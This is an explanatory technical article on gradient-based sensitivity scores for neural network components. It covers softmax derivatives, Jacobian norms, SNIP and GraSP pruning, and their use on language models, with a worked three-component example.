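# Gradient-Based Sensitivity Scores for Neural Network Components: Jacobian Norms, SNIP and Saliency Maps

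## What a gradient-based sensitivity score measures

A gradient-based sensitivity score measures how much a neural network's output changes when one component of the network or its input changes slightly. A component may be a weight (a number adjusted during training), a whole layer of weights, a pixel of an image, or one dimension of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word in a language model).

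The Jacobian norm, SNIP (originally a pruning method) and saliency maps are three common families of score. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared them with their own newer measure, first-order local influence (FI), on language models and on models that also take images. The scores can rank the same components differently because they turn derivatives into a single number in different ways.

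### Logits, probabilities and multiple-choice answers

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network that works as a classifier ends in one number per class, the logit, and a higher logit means a more likely class. Logits may be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the sum:

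$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of an image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the predicted class is chicken. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable.

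Log-probabilities are convenient because we can compare two classes by subtraction. The margin is the log-probability of the predicted class minus that of the next most probable class. The prediction changes when the margin reaches zero.

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or word fragments) in its vocabulary. Given a text, it computes a logit for every token, and the softmax converts these logits into each token's probability of coming next. Only a few tokens matter in a multiple-choice question. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, instruct the model to reply with a single letter, take the logits of A, B, C and D at the last position of the prompt, apply the softmax to those four alone and count the most probable letter as the answer. Dai and colleagues also treat such questions as a four-class problem.

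Restricting the softmax to the four letters discards the probability of every other token. If A has a probability of 0.30 in the full vocabulary and the four letters together have 0.50, the restricted softmax gives A a probability of 0.60. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes the two probabilities and cautions that both describe only the first token, so neither is the probability of the final answer when a model writes out its reasoning first. A sensitivity score computed at that first token has the same limitation.

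### Gradients and the first-order approximation

The derivative of an output with respect to a component is the rate at which the output changes as the component changes. The gradient lists the derivatives of one output with respect to many components. When there are several outputs, their gradients form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian.

Nudging billions of weights one at a time and rerunning the network after each nudge would be impractical. Backpropagation gets the same information with far less computation. It runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate results, then works backwards from the output to the weights and the input, using the chain rule to multiply local rates of change. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) classes the procedure as a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation and notes that it may need more memory in practice. One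 backward sweep gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every component, whereas forward-mode differentiation, as *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) explains, needs a separate evaluation for each component. Because each backward sweep covers only one output, a score that needs separate gradients for all four answer choices generally needs four sweeps, which makes scores based on a single class attractive.

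Gradients matter for sensitivity because of the first-order approximation. If $\omega$ stands for the current values of the components, $\delta$ for small changes to them and $f$ for the output, then

$$f(\omega + \delta) \approx f(\omega) + \nabla f(\omega) \cdot \delta$$

The last term multiplies each change by the matching derivative and adds up the products. For a smooth function, the error shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so the approximation is exact only for infinitesimal changes. A score that uses only first derivatives is called a first-order score.

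Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used this approximation to study why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers. They multiplied the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability by the difference between the two prompts' internal representations. To first order, the change in log-probability cannot exceed the length of the gradient times the distance between the representations. In Llama 3.2 3B, on questions from the ARC Challenge set, the gradient was smaller in later layers than in early ones, but the distance grew from close to 0 to about 70 and the product rose. A small gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a stable output, because the gradient is a rate of change and the size of the disturbance also matters. The approximation is meant for small changes, so it may be less accurate at a distance of 70.

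Class probabilities all pass through the softmax, so its derivative is the piece of calculus that the scores have in common. The quotient rule, as *FlashBoB* (2026) sets out in a derivation for another purpose, gives

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = p_k(\delta_{kj} - p_j)$$

where $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k$ and $j$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Raising one logit thus takes probability from every other class, in proportion to what each one has.

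The logarithm makes the result simpler still. Taking logs of the softmax gives $\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose that a component $\omega$ moves logit $i$ at the rate $r_i$. The first term then changes at the rate $r_i$. The derivative of the second term with respect to each logit is that class's probability (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves this by a short expansion), so by the chain rule it changes at the rate $\sum_j p_j r_j$. Together:

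$$\frac{d \log p_i}{d\omega} = r_i - \sum_j p_j r_j$$

The log-probability of a class changes at the rate of its own logit minus the probability-weighted mean of the rates at which all the logits change. A component that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect on the log-probability, and a class can lose probability when the logits of other classes rise, even if its own logit stays constant.

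*DataDignity* (2026), a study of how to trace a language model's answers to its training data, gives the same rule for the model's last hidden layer. There the gradient of a token's log-probability points towards that token's output direction and away from the probability-weighted average direction. Omitting the average to simplify the calculation can matter when competing tokens hold substantial probability, which is when an answer is easiest to overturn.

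### Four choices that define a score

A gradient-based sensitivity score reduces the derivatives from backpropagation to one number per component. Defining a score requires choosing which output to differentiate, which component to perturb, how to weight the derivative, and how to combine the results over examples.

The output may be a logit, a probability, a log-probability or the training loss, and it may belong to one class or to all of them. For image classifiers, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) differentiates the score of a single class. Dai and colleagues use the negative log-probability of the predicted class. SNIP uses the loss, which for a classifier is usually the negative log-probability of the correct label. These two negative log-probabilities are the same when the model predicts the correct label, but otherwise they give sensitivities for two different classes.

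Derivatives with respect to pixels or embedding dimensions describe how sensitive the network's output is to changes in one input, and derivatives with respect to weights describe how much the network depends on its own parts. Derivatives can also be taken with respect to activations, the values that pass between layers. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) reviews scores of all these kinds that are used to rank untrained network designs by the accuracy they are likely to reach. Among these, a gradient norm and SNIP use weights, an approximation to Fisher information uses activations, and a covariance score uses gradients with respect to the input.

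A raw derivative measures the effect of adding a fixed amount to a component. Multiplying it by the component's current value measures the effect of a fixed percentage change instead. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) show in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* that a weight times the derivative of the loss with respect to it equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. A weight of 10 with a derivative of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 with a derivative of 10 both give a product of 1, although their raw derivatives differ by a factor of 100. Smilkov and colleagues point out a drawback of this multiplication for images. If black has the value 0, a black pixel can never appear on the saliency map, even when the object of interest is a black ball.

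Other weightings suit other kinds of damage, such as the rounding errors that quantisation introduces by storing weights with fewer bits. *ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity scores for quantisation that differ mainly in how they weight the gradient. LLM-MQ multiplies the gradient by the rounding error, and TACQ multiplies that product by the weight.

When scores are averaged over examples, the result depends largely on how signs are treated. A weight with a derivative of +2 on one example and −2 on another has a signed average of 0, an average absolute value of 2 and an average square of 4. This cancellation is expected in a trained network because training tends towards a point where the average gradient of the loss is close to zero. Several of the quantisation methods that Li and colleagues list in *ScaleBITS* therefore use squared gradients or other estimates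 of curvature instead of the plain gradient. The treatment of signs also matters within a single example, when a layer's score sums over many weights or a pixel's score sums over three colour channels.

These decisions have practical consequences. In *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019) split pruning scores into similar parts: the quantity used (weights or activations), the formula for each element, the method of summing, and a scaling factor. They recombined these parts into 396 scores. The best score for each network was a new combination rather than a published one, and the summing and scaling had a large effect. The networks were fairly small image classifiers, all on one dataset, so the winning formulas may not carry over to language models. It is easier to generalise the warning against treating scores based on the same derivative as interchangeable.

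### What the scores are for

Some users want to know which parts of an input an answer depends on. To show this, Smilkov and colleagues display the gradient of a class score as a heat map over the image. The raw maps are noisy and only roughly match the regions a person would pick out, so their method averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Dai and colleagues look for fragility instead. In one case, masking the ten pixels with the highest FI made the model Qwen-VL answer a question about an ocean food web incorrectly, although those pixels were unrelated to the question.

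Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller and faster, and a sensitivity score helps identify the weights whose removal should do the least harm. The highest-scoring weights show where the network is vulnerable. Datta and colleagues set about 1,500 weights of Llama 3.2 3B to zero, roughly one in two million, and performance fell to nearly nothing on most of their test sets. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did less damage. Setting a weight to zero is not a small change, however, and a first-order score is not guaranteed to be accurate for large changes.

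Engineers can also use a ranking to decide which parts of a network to protect. In quantisation, they keep the sensitive weights or layers at higher precision, though researchers disagree about how best to measure sensitivity. *FAMPWQ* (2026) rejects raw gradient norms as too coarse and measures how a layer's Fisher information shifts under noise that imitates rounding. Model merging, which combines the weights of two specialised models into one, can use the same kind of protection. Dai and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a medical one and kept the weights with the highest Fisher information at their original values. This raised mean accuracy from 0.524 to 0.533 under plain averaging, but under task arithmetic, another merging method, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.587 to 0.586.

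### An example with three components

A small example lets us compare the scores. A model answers a three-choice question and gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25, so its answer is A. Three components, X, Y and Z, each have a current value of 1. Raising X by one unit leaves A's logit unchanged, adds 5 to B's and subtracts 7 from C's. Raising Y by one unit adds 1 to A's logit and leaves the others unchanged. Raising Z by one unit adds 0.001 to A's logit and also leaves the others unchanged. These effects are exactly proportional to the change in the component, whatever its size.

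Each log-probability changes at its logit's rate minus the component's mean rate. For X the mean rate is 0.35 × 5 − 0.25 × 7 = 0, so the log-probabilities change at the same rates as the logits, and A's log-probability does not change to first order. For Y the mean rate is 0.40 × 1 = 0.40, so A's log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and each of the others at −0.40.

| Component | Logit rates (A, B, C) | Mean rate | Log-probability rates (A, B, C) | Smallest change that alters the answer |
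|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 5, −7 | 0 | 0, 5, −7 | +0.027 |
| Y | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 | −0.134 |
| Z | 0.001, 0, 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0006, −0.0004, −0.0004 | −134 |

The last column follows from the gaps between the logits. A's logit exceeds B's by log(0.40/0.35), or 0.1335. Raising X closes this gap at a rate of 5 per unit, so the two logits are equal after a rise of 0.1335/5 = 0.0267, and any further rise changes the answer. Lowering X closes the gap between A and C at 7 per unit, but that gap is 0.470, so X would have to fall by 0.067. Changing Y can change the answer only by lowering A's logit by 0.1335, which takes a change of −0.134. Z would have to change a thousand times as much.

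These distances are exact, because they depend on differences between logits and the softmax preserves their order. The first-order approximation is needed only to estimate how far a probability moves. At Y's tipping point, it predicts that A's log-probability falls by 0.080, and the true fall is 0.082. At X's tipping point, it predicts no fall, and A's probability falls only from 0.400 to 0.397, while B's rises from 0.350 to 0.397.

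The true order of fragility is therefore X, Y, Z. All three components start at 1, so the order is the same whether the change is measured in units or as a percentage of the current value. The percentage change is less than 3% for X, about 13% for Y and more than 13,000% for Z.

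## The Jacobian norm: how much all class probabilities move

In the running example, a small rise in X changes the answer from A to B while A's probability hardly moves, because B gains what C loses. The Jacobian norm includes this change because it adds up the movement of every class's probability. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) used it to study why some image classifiers are more accurate than others on images outside their training data.

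### From a matrix to a score

Let $p_i$ be the probability of class $i$ after the softmax and $x_j$ the value of input element $j$, such as a pixel. The Jacobian has a row for each class and a column for each input element:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Novak and colleagues reduce this matrix to one number with the Frobenius norm, which squares every entry, adds the squares and takes the square root:

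$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j J_{ij}^2}$$

Without the squaring, the sum would be 0 for every network, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the entries in each column therefore add up to 0. Novak and colleagues average the norm over a set of test images. They need no labels, because the formula does not use the correct answers.

Their norm describes a whole input. To score a single component, we can keep only that component's column. A probability changes at a rate equal to the probability itself times the rate of its logarithm. If the component moves logit $i$ at the rate $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the probability-weighted mean of these rates, the score is

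$$\|J_\omega\| = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,(r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

Raising X increases B's probability at a rate of 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 per unit and reduces C's at the same rate, 0.25 × 7 = 1.75. A's probability does not change, so the score is the square root of 1.75² + 1.75², or 2.47.

| Component | Probability rates (A, B, C) | Jacobian norm | Size of the smallest change that alters the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
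| X | 0, 1.75, −1.75 | 2.47 | 0.027 |
| Y | 0.24, −0.14, −0.10 | 0.295 | 0.134 |
| Z | 0.00024, −0.00014, −0.00010 | 0.0003 | 134 |

The norm ranks the three components correctly by fragility, but the ratios between its scores are less accurate. X scores 8.4 times as high as Y, yet the change needed to alter the answer is only 5 times as large for Y as for X. The fall in C's probability adds to X's score, even though the answer depends on whether A or B is more probable. The scores also depend on the units of each component, as *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out.

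### Average and worst-case disturbances

The Frobenius norm has a natural interpretation in terms of random noise. Suppose that independent Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and a small variance $\epsilon$, disturbs every input element. To first order, the probability of class $i$ changes by $\sum_j J_{ij}\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is the noise in element $j$. Squaring this sum produces products of the noise in different elements, such as $\Delta_1\Delta_2$. These average to 0 because the noise values are independent and have mean 0. Only the terms $J_{ij}^2\Delta_j^2$ remain, and $\Delta_j^2$ averages $\epsilon$. Adding over the classes gives

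$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta p\|^2 \approx \epsilon \sum_i\sum_j J_{ij}^2 = \epsilon\,\|J\|_F^2$$

The squared norm is therefore the expected squared change in the output per unit of noise variance. In the running example, the squared scores of X, Y and Z add up to 6.21. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the three components has a variance of 0.0001, so the expected squared change is 0.00062 and the probabilities typically move by about 0.025. X accounts for almost 99% of the expected squared change.

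The calculation assumes that the noise in each component is independent. If two components change together, their effects may reinforce each other or cancel, and we can't determine which from their separate scores. We can from the matrix $J^\top J$, whose diagonal entries are the components' squared scores and whose off-diagonal entries measure how much two components push the outputs in the same direction. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, use averages of such matrices to compare the internal representations of different networks.

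An attacker would look for the small input change that does the most damage. The spectral norm measures this worst case as the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch any small change. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, each with its own stretching factor, called a singular value. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, while the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the singular values. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) argues that the Frobenius norm reflects the most damaging direction only indirectly and is therefore likely to be a weaker basis for defending networks against attacks.

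The two norms cannot be very far apart in a classifier with few classes. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives the relation

$$\frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\operatorname{rank}(J)} \le \|J\|_2^2 \le \|J\|_F^2$$

where $\|J\|_2$ is the spectral norm and the rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. With ten classes the rank is at most 9, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the Frobenius norm is at most three times the spectral norm. In the running example, the values are 2.49 and 2.48, because X dominates both.

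A low Jacobian norm is better evidence of resistance to random noise than of resistance to attack. Even when the norms are similar, a deliberate disturbance can do much more damage than a random one of the same length. Novak and colleagues' largest experiment used colour images of 24 by 24 pixels, or 1,728 input values. Random noise spreads over all 1,728 directions, but at most 9 of them affect the ten probabilities. To first order, the worst disturbance of a given length must therefore move the output at least $\sqrt{1728/9}$, or nearly 14, times as far as a typical random one.

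Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, identified a case in which the Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. They studied data that cover the input space too thinly to reveal a smooth structure. They proved that if the combined size of the Jacobian and the constant term is capped at each training point, the classifier with the lowest loss has a Jacobian of rank one. Its output responds only to changes in the direction of the training example. The two norms are equal because a rank-one Jacobian has only one non-zero singular value.

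### The cost, and a cheaper estimate

Computing the exact norm takes one backward pass per class, which is slow for an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The spectral norm is even harder to compute because it also requires finding the largest singular value. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a common shortcut that limits the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. The product of these norms is only an upper bound on the norm of the whole network, so the shortcut may restrict the network more than necessary.

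Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the Frobenius norm from random combinations of the outputs. They draw a random vector $v$ of length 1, with one entry per class, and use it to form a weighted sum of the outputs. A single backward sweep gives the gradient of that sum. Its squared length, multiplied by the number of classes $C$, equals the squared norm on average:

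$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|^2$$

The derivation resembles the one for Gaussian noise, except that the randomness is now on the output side. Products of different entries of $v$ average to 0, and each squared entry averages $1/C$, which the factor $C$ cancels. The paper's finite-sample formula omits this factor, but its algorithm includes it. The error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of random vectors.

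Jacobian regularisation adds a multiple of the squared norm to the training loss, so training favours networks whose outputs change little. Hoffman and colleagues estimated the norm with only one random vector per image, which was enough because the errors largely averaged out over batches of 100 images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the norm fell from 32.9 to 1.1 while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. Training took about 1.3 times as much computation as usual. The regularised networks were also more robust to random noise and deliberate attacks, so lowering the average-case norm helped in the worst case, at least on this simple task.

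A single random vector is much less reliable for scoring one component on one example. The squared score of X is 6.125, but a single vector can give any estimate from 0 to 18.4, depending on how it weights B and C. With three or four answer choices, the exact calculation takes so little compute that the estimate is unnecessary.

Hoffman and colleagues regularise the Jacobian of the logits, whereas Novak and colleagues measure the Jacobian of the probabilities, so their values are not comparable. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), which used random projections before Hoffman and colleagues did, compared the two Jacobians on 2,000 MNIST training images and found that regularising that of the logits worked somewhat better. This is probably because a network can shrink the Jacobian of its probabilities by becoming more confident. Regularisation can also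 be too strong. Walker and colleagues found that forcing the Jacobian to zero severely damaged performance, because the network's output then stops depending on the input within each region.

### What Novak and colleagues found

Large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still differ widely in accuracy on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's training accuracy and its test accuracy. Novak and colleagues wanted to know whether networks with a smaller gap were also less sensitive to changes in their inputs.

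They trained several hundred thousand fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The networks differed in width, depth, activation function, training method and other settings. Most comparisons included only networks with 100% accuracy on their training data, so that differences in the generalisation gap did not come from failing to fit that data. One comparison covered 2,160 such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with a lower average Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, and this held on every dataset they tried.

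They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Training on random labels raised both the norm and the gap, while training on small batches instead of the full dataset lowered both. These results make it less likely that the correlation arose only from comparing very different networks, but they do not prove that low sensitivity causes good generalisation.

Novak and colleagues report in a footnote that the norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well, but they do not show the data. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the opposite for convolutional networks. Across four families of these networks on CIFAR-10, the norm's correlation with test loss was only 0.116 when computed from the probabilities, but 0.414 when computed from the logits. Their own measure, the variance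 of the average logit under input noise, reached 0.648 and took less than a tenth of the time to compute. However, it does not detect a disturbance that raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount, because the average stays the same.

The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since they used different kinds of network and predicted different quantities. The generalisation gap counts every error equally, while the test loss penalises confident errors most heavily. The norm of the probabilities is also most misleading for confident errors.

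### Why a confident error can look stable

Novak and colleagues examine the relation between the norm and the loss in an appendix. Let $y$ be the correct class, $p_y$ its probability and $l = -\log p_y$ the loss. The row of the Jacobian for class $y$ is $p_y$ times the difference between the gradient of its own logit and the probability-weighted mean gradient. They simplify its squared length by dropping the products of different logits' gradients and by assuming that every logit's gradient has about the same squared length, $M$. For $n$ classes this gives

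$$\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}M}\;p_y(1-p_y)\;\lesssim\;\|J_y\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{2M}\;p_y(1-p_y)$$

The factor $p_y(1-p_y)$ is close to 0 when the probability of the correct class is near 0 or 1. It peaks at a probability of one half, where the loss is 0.69. Above that loss, worse predictions have smaller norms.

This result covers only the Jacobian's row for the correct class. The full norm can't be smaller than the norm of any one row, so the left-hand side is also a lower bound for the full norm. To approximate the full norm, Novak and colleagues assume that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong classes. With ten classes, the norm then levels off at about $0.31\sqrt{M}$ as $p_y$ approaches 0. A confident error breaks this assumption because one wrong class holds nearly all the probability. Every entry of the Jacobian then shrinks towards 0, and so does the full norm.

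The images with the very highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, so a high norm was a useful warning. However, some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images, so a low norm did not show that the answer was right.

The simplifications can noticeably change the result for individual components. If B were the correct answer in the running example, the true rate at which X moves its probability would be 1.75, but dropping the products gives 1.29. The gap arises because X raises B's logit and lowers C's, and the omitted product contains the combined effect. The bounds are more useful for explaining the overall shape of the relation than for calculating a score.

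This happens because the softmax saturates. When one option has nearly all the probability, even a sizeable change in the logits moves very little of it. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) derives an exact worst-case measure of sensitivity for the softmax that transformers, the networks behind most language models, use to distribute attention. The measure is proportional to $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the combined probability of a group of options, and the group is chosen to bring $q$ as close as possible to one half. In the running example, the best group is A alone, with $q$ = 0.40, and the result is 96% of the maximum. If one option has all the probability, the result is 0.

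Suppose the model had instead given A a probability of 0.998 and B and C 0.001 each, while X moved the logits as before. X's score would fall from 2.47 to 0.0088, a factor of 280. The smallest change that alters the answer would grow from 0.027 to 0.99, a factor of 37. The answer is harder to overturn, but by much less than the fall in the norm suggests. All these numbers would be the same if the correct answer were B.

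### Tests on language models

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, used the norm to measure how Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for all possible next tokens respond to changes in its last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. The last layer is simple enough to give an exact formula, so they needed no backward sweeps. The formula is the one for a single component, summed over all the dimensions of the hidden state. Their stability score is 1 divided by the norm, so a higher score means less sensitivity.

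One mathematics problem produced an extreme case of a confident error. With worked examples in the prompt, the model answered correctly and had a stability score of 8.2. With a reworded question, a different instruction and no examples, it answered incorrectly and the score rose to about 49,450, while the gap between the top two logits grew only from 3.25 to 11.29. The score is best read as a relative index, because a first-order approximation can't be trusted over distances that large.

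The norm can also be low when the model is uncertain. The formula squares each probability, so the norm tends to shrink when thousands of tokens each have a small probability. Across 309 varied prompts, the stability score had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens that shared the probability. Among 360 prompts on which the model was confident, that correlation nearly vanished, and the score instead rose with the gap between the top two logits (a correlation of 0.62). The norm needs to be read alongside the probabilities, particularly when the softmax covers the whole vocabulary.

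The score was still useful in practice. When Liu, Wang and colleagues chose prompts for stability as well as accuracy, worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt was 0.65, compared with 0.40 for prompts chosen to make the correct answer as probable as possible. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.70.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) traces influence from the last hidden state back through every layer to the individual tokens of the prompt. It uses the Jacobian that describes how the last hidden state responds to a change in one token's embedding. Computing the full Jacobian would take one backward pass per dimension of the hidden state. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) computes the full Frobenius norm this way to measure how much surrounding sound a speech model uses. *Jacobian Scopes* instead keeps a single direction of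 the hidden state, so one backward pass covers all tokens.

The method has three versions, which differ in the direction they keep. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of a chosen token. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state, which controls how sharply the probabilities peak. Fisher Scope uses the direction that most changes the whole distribution. It calculates this change as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Unlikely tokens count for more in this measure than in the Frobenius norm, because KL divergence weights each class by its probability and the Frobenius norm weights it by the square of its probability.

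To test the scores, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. Fisher or Temperature Scope did significantly better than the strongest established gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The differences were often small. For Llama 3.2 1B on the last-word task, the average fall was 1.32, compared with 1.28 for the best established method. An older method did best on translation with Gemma 3 4B.

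Scores for the whole distribution did well even though the test concerns only one token. The experiment did not include the Frobenius norm of the probabilities, so it supports the general idea of covering all the outputs more than this particular formula. Using 256 directions in Fisher Scope instead of one improved the results for Llama 3.2 1B only slightly, which suggests that one well-chosen direction can hold most of the useful information.

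Some researchers also substitute the gradient of a single output to save compute. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) estimates the norm of the logit Jacobian for one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but compares 16 models using the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token. It states that this is a proxy and a different quantity. Some other papers use "Jacobian norm" loosely, for the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability alone. That score is 0 for X, while the full Jacobian norm is 2.47.

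## SNIP: weight times gradient as a measure of a connection's importance

SNIP, short for single-shot network pruning, scores a network's weights. It needs labeled data, unlike the Jacobian norm, which researchers mostly use to study inputs. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) designed SNIP to choose which weights to remove before training starts. Most earlier methods trained the full network first and then alternated between removing weights and retraining. Lee and colleagues wanted to prune once, at the start, and train only the weights that remained.

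### From a switch to a score

The derivation begins by attaching a switch $c_j$ to each weight $w_j$, so that the network uses $c_j w_j$ in place of $w_j$. A switch set to 1 leaves the connection as it was, and a switch set to 0 removes it. Let $L$ be the average loss over a set of labelled examples. With every other switch at 1, the effect of connection $j$ on the loss is

$$\Delta L_j = L(c_j = 1) - L(c_j = 0)$$

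Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the network for every weight. Lee and colleagues therefore let the switch take values between 0 and 1, and calculate how fast the loss changes as the switch begins to move away from 1. By the chain rule, this rate is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $c_j w_j$, times the derivative of that product with respect to $c_j$. The second factor is simply $w_j$, so

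$$g_j = \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this value for every weight. Like any product of a weight and its gradient, it measures the effect of changing the weight by a given percentage.

Connection sensitivity is the absolute value of $g_j$, divided by the total over all $m$ weights:

$$s_j = \frac{|g_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} |g_k|}$$

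The division makes the scores add up to 1 without changing their order. The user decides how many weights to keep, keeps those with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero and trains the network in the usual way. Weights from all layers are ranked together, so one layer may lose far more of its weights than another.

Lee and colleagues deliberately take the absolute value of $g_j$, because a large value of either sign shows that the connection can influence the loss. A positive $g_j$ means that weakening the connection would lower the loss, so a method designed only to avoid raising the loss would delete it. SNIP keeps the connection if $g_j$ is large, because the weights are random before training, and a connection that does harm at that point can become useful once training adjusts it.

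### Results on untrained networks

The score requires one mini-batch of labelled examples, with 100 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 128 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs). It also requires sensible starting weights, for which Lee and colleagues recommend variance scaling. This method sets the spread of the random weights in each layer so that signals keep roughly the same strength throughout the network. The choice of starting weights made little difference to simple networks, but a recurrent network called GRU-s had an error of 47.6% when scored with ordinary random weights and 1.8% with variance scaling.

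The main results compare each pruned network with the same network trained in full:

| Network | Task | Weights removed | Error in full | Error after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 95% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 98% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| LeNet-5-Caffe | MNIST | 99% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| AlexNet-s | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 14.12% | 14.99% |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 97% | 8.26% | 8.00% |
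| WRN-16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 6.21% | 6.63% |

The networks kept almost all their accuracy, and two improved slightly. However, *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that the full networks had been less accurate than they should have been. In the original results, pruning raised the VGG-like network's accuracy from 91.7% to 92.0%, an apparent gain of 0.3 percentage points. In the 2020 paper's version, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, a loss of 1.5 points. Across the five networks retrained for that paper, pruning lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 1.8 points, which is still a modest loss for removing at least 95% of the weights.

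Lee and colleagues also wanted to show that SNIP keeps the right connections. They scored LeNet-300-100 using images of a single digit and mapped the surviving first-layer weights back onto the pixels. The maps looked like the digit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score can be split into three factors, as Frankle and colleagues show:

$$|g_j| = \left|\,w_j \cdot a_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\right|$$

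Here $a_j$ is the activation that enters through the connection and $z$ is the total input of the receiving neuron. In the first layer, $a_j$ is the value of a pixel. If the background has the value 0, connections from background pixels score 0 regardless of how important they might be to the network, so the map partly reproduces the brightness of the image. Multiplying gradients by pixel values causes the same problem in saliency maps.

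### Connections that depend on each other

SNIP estimates the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay in place, but then removes most of the weights at once. Suppose an input $x$ passes through two weights in succession, $u$ and $v$, so the output is $uvx$. The derivative with respect to $v$ is $ux$. If pruning removes $u$, this derivative becomes zero and $v$ no longer affects the output, although $v$'s score was computed while $u$ was present.

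Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, made this objection and proposed an alternative called GraSP. They also questioned the value of measuring effects on the loss at the start, when the network does no better than chance. What matters then, they argued, is whether the pruned network can still learn. They judged this by the squared length of the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the weights, because a longer gradient means that a small training step lowers the loss by more. If pruning changes the weights by $\delta$, the squared length changes to first order by

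$$2\,\delta^\top H g$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entries describe how a change in one weight alters the gradient of another. Removing weight $j$ means $\delta_j = -w_j$, which gives GraSP's score, $-w_j (Hg)_j$. A negative score means that the removal would shorten the gradient, so GraSP keeps the weights with the lowest scores. If $H$ were the identity matrix, the score would match SNIP's apart from the sign.

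GraSP accounts for how each removal affects the gradients of all other weights. But because its formula is linear in $\delta$, it predicts the effect of several removals by adding up their separate effects, ignoring interactions between them.

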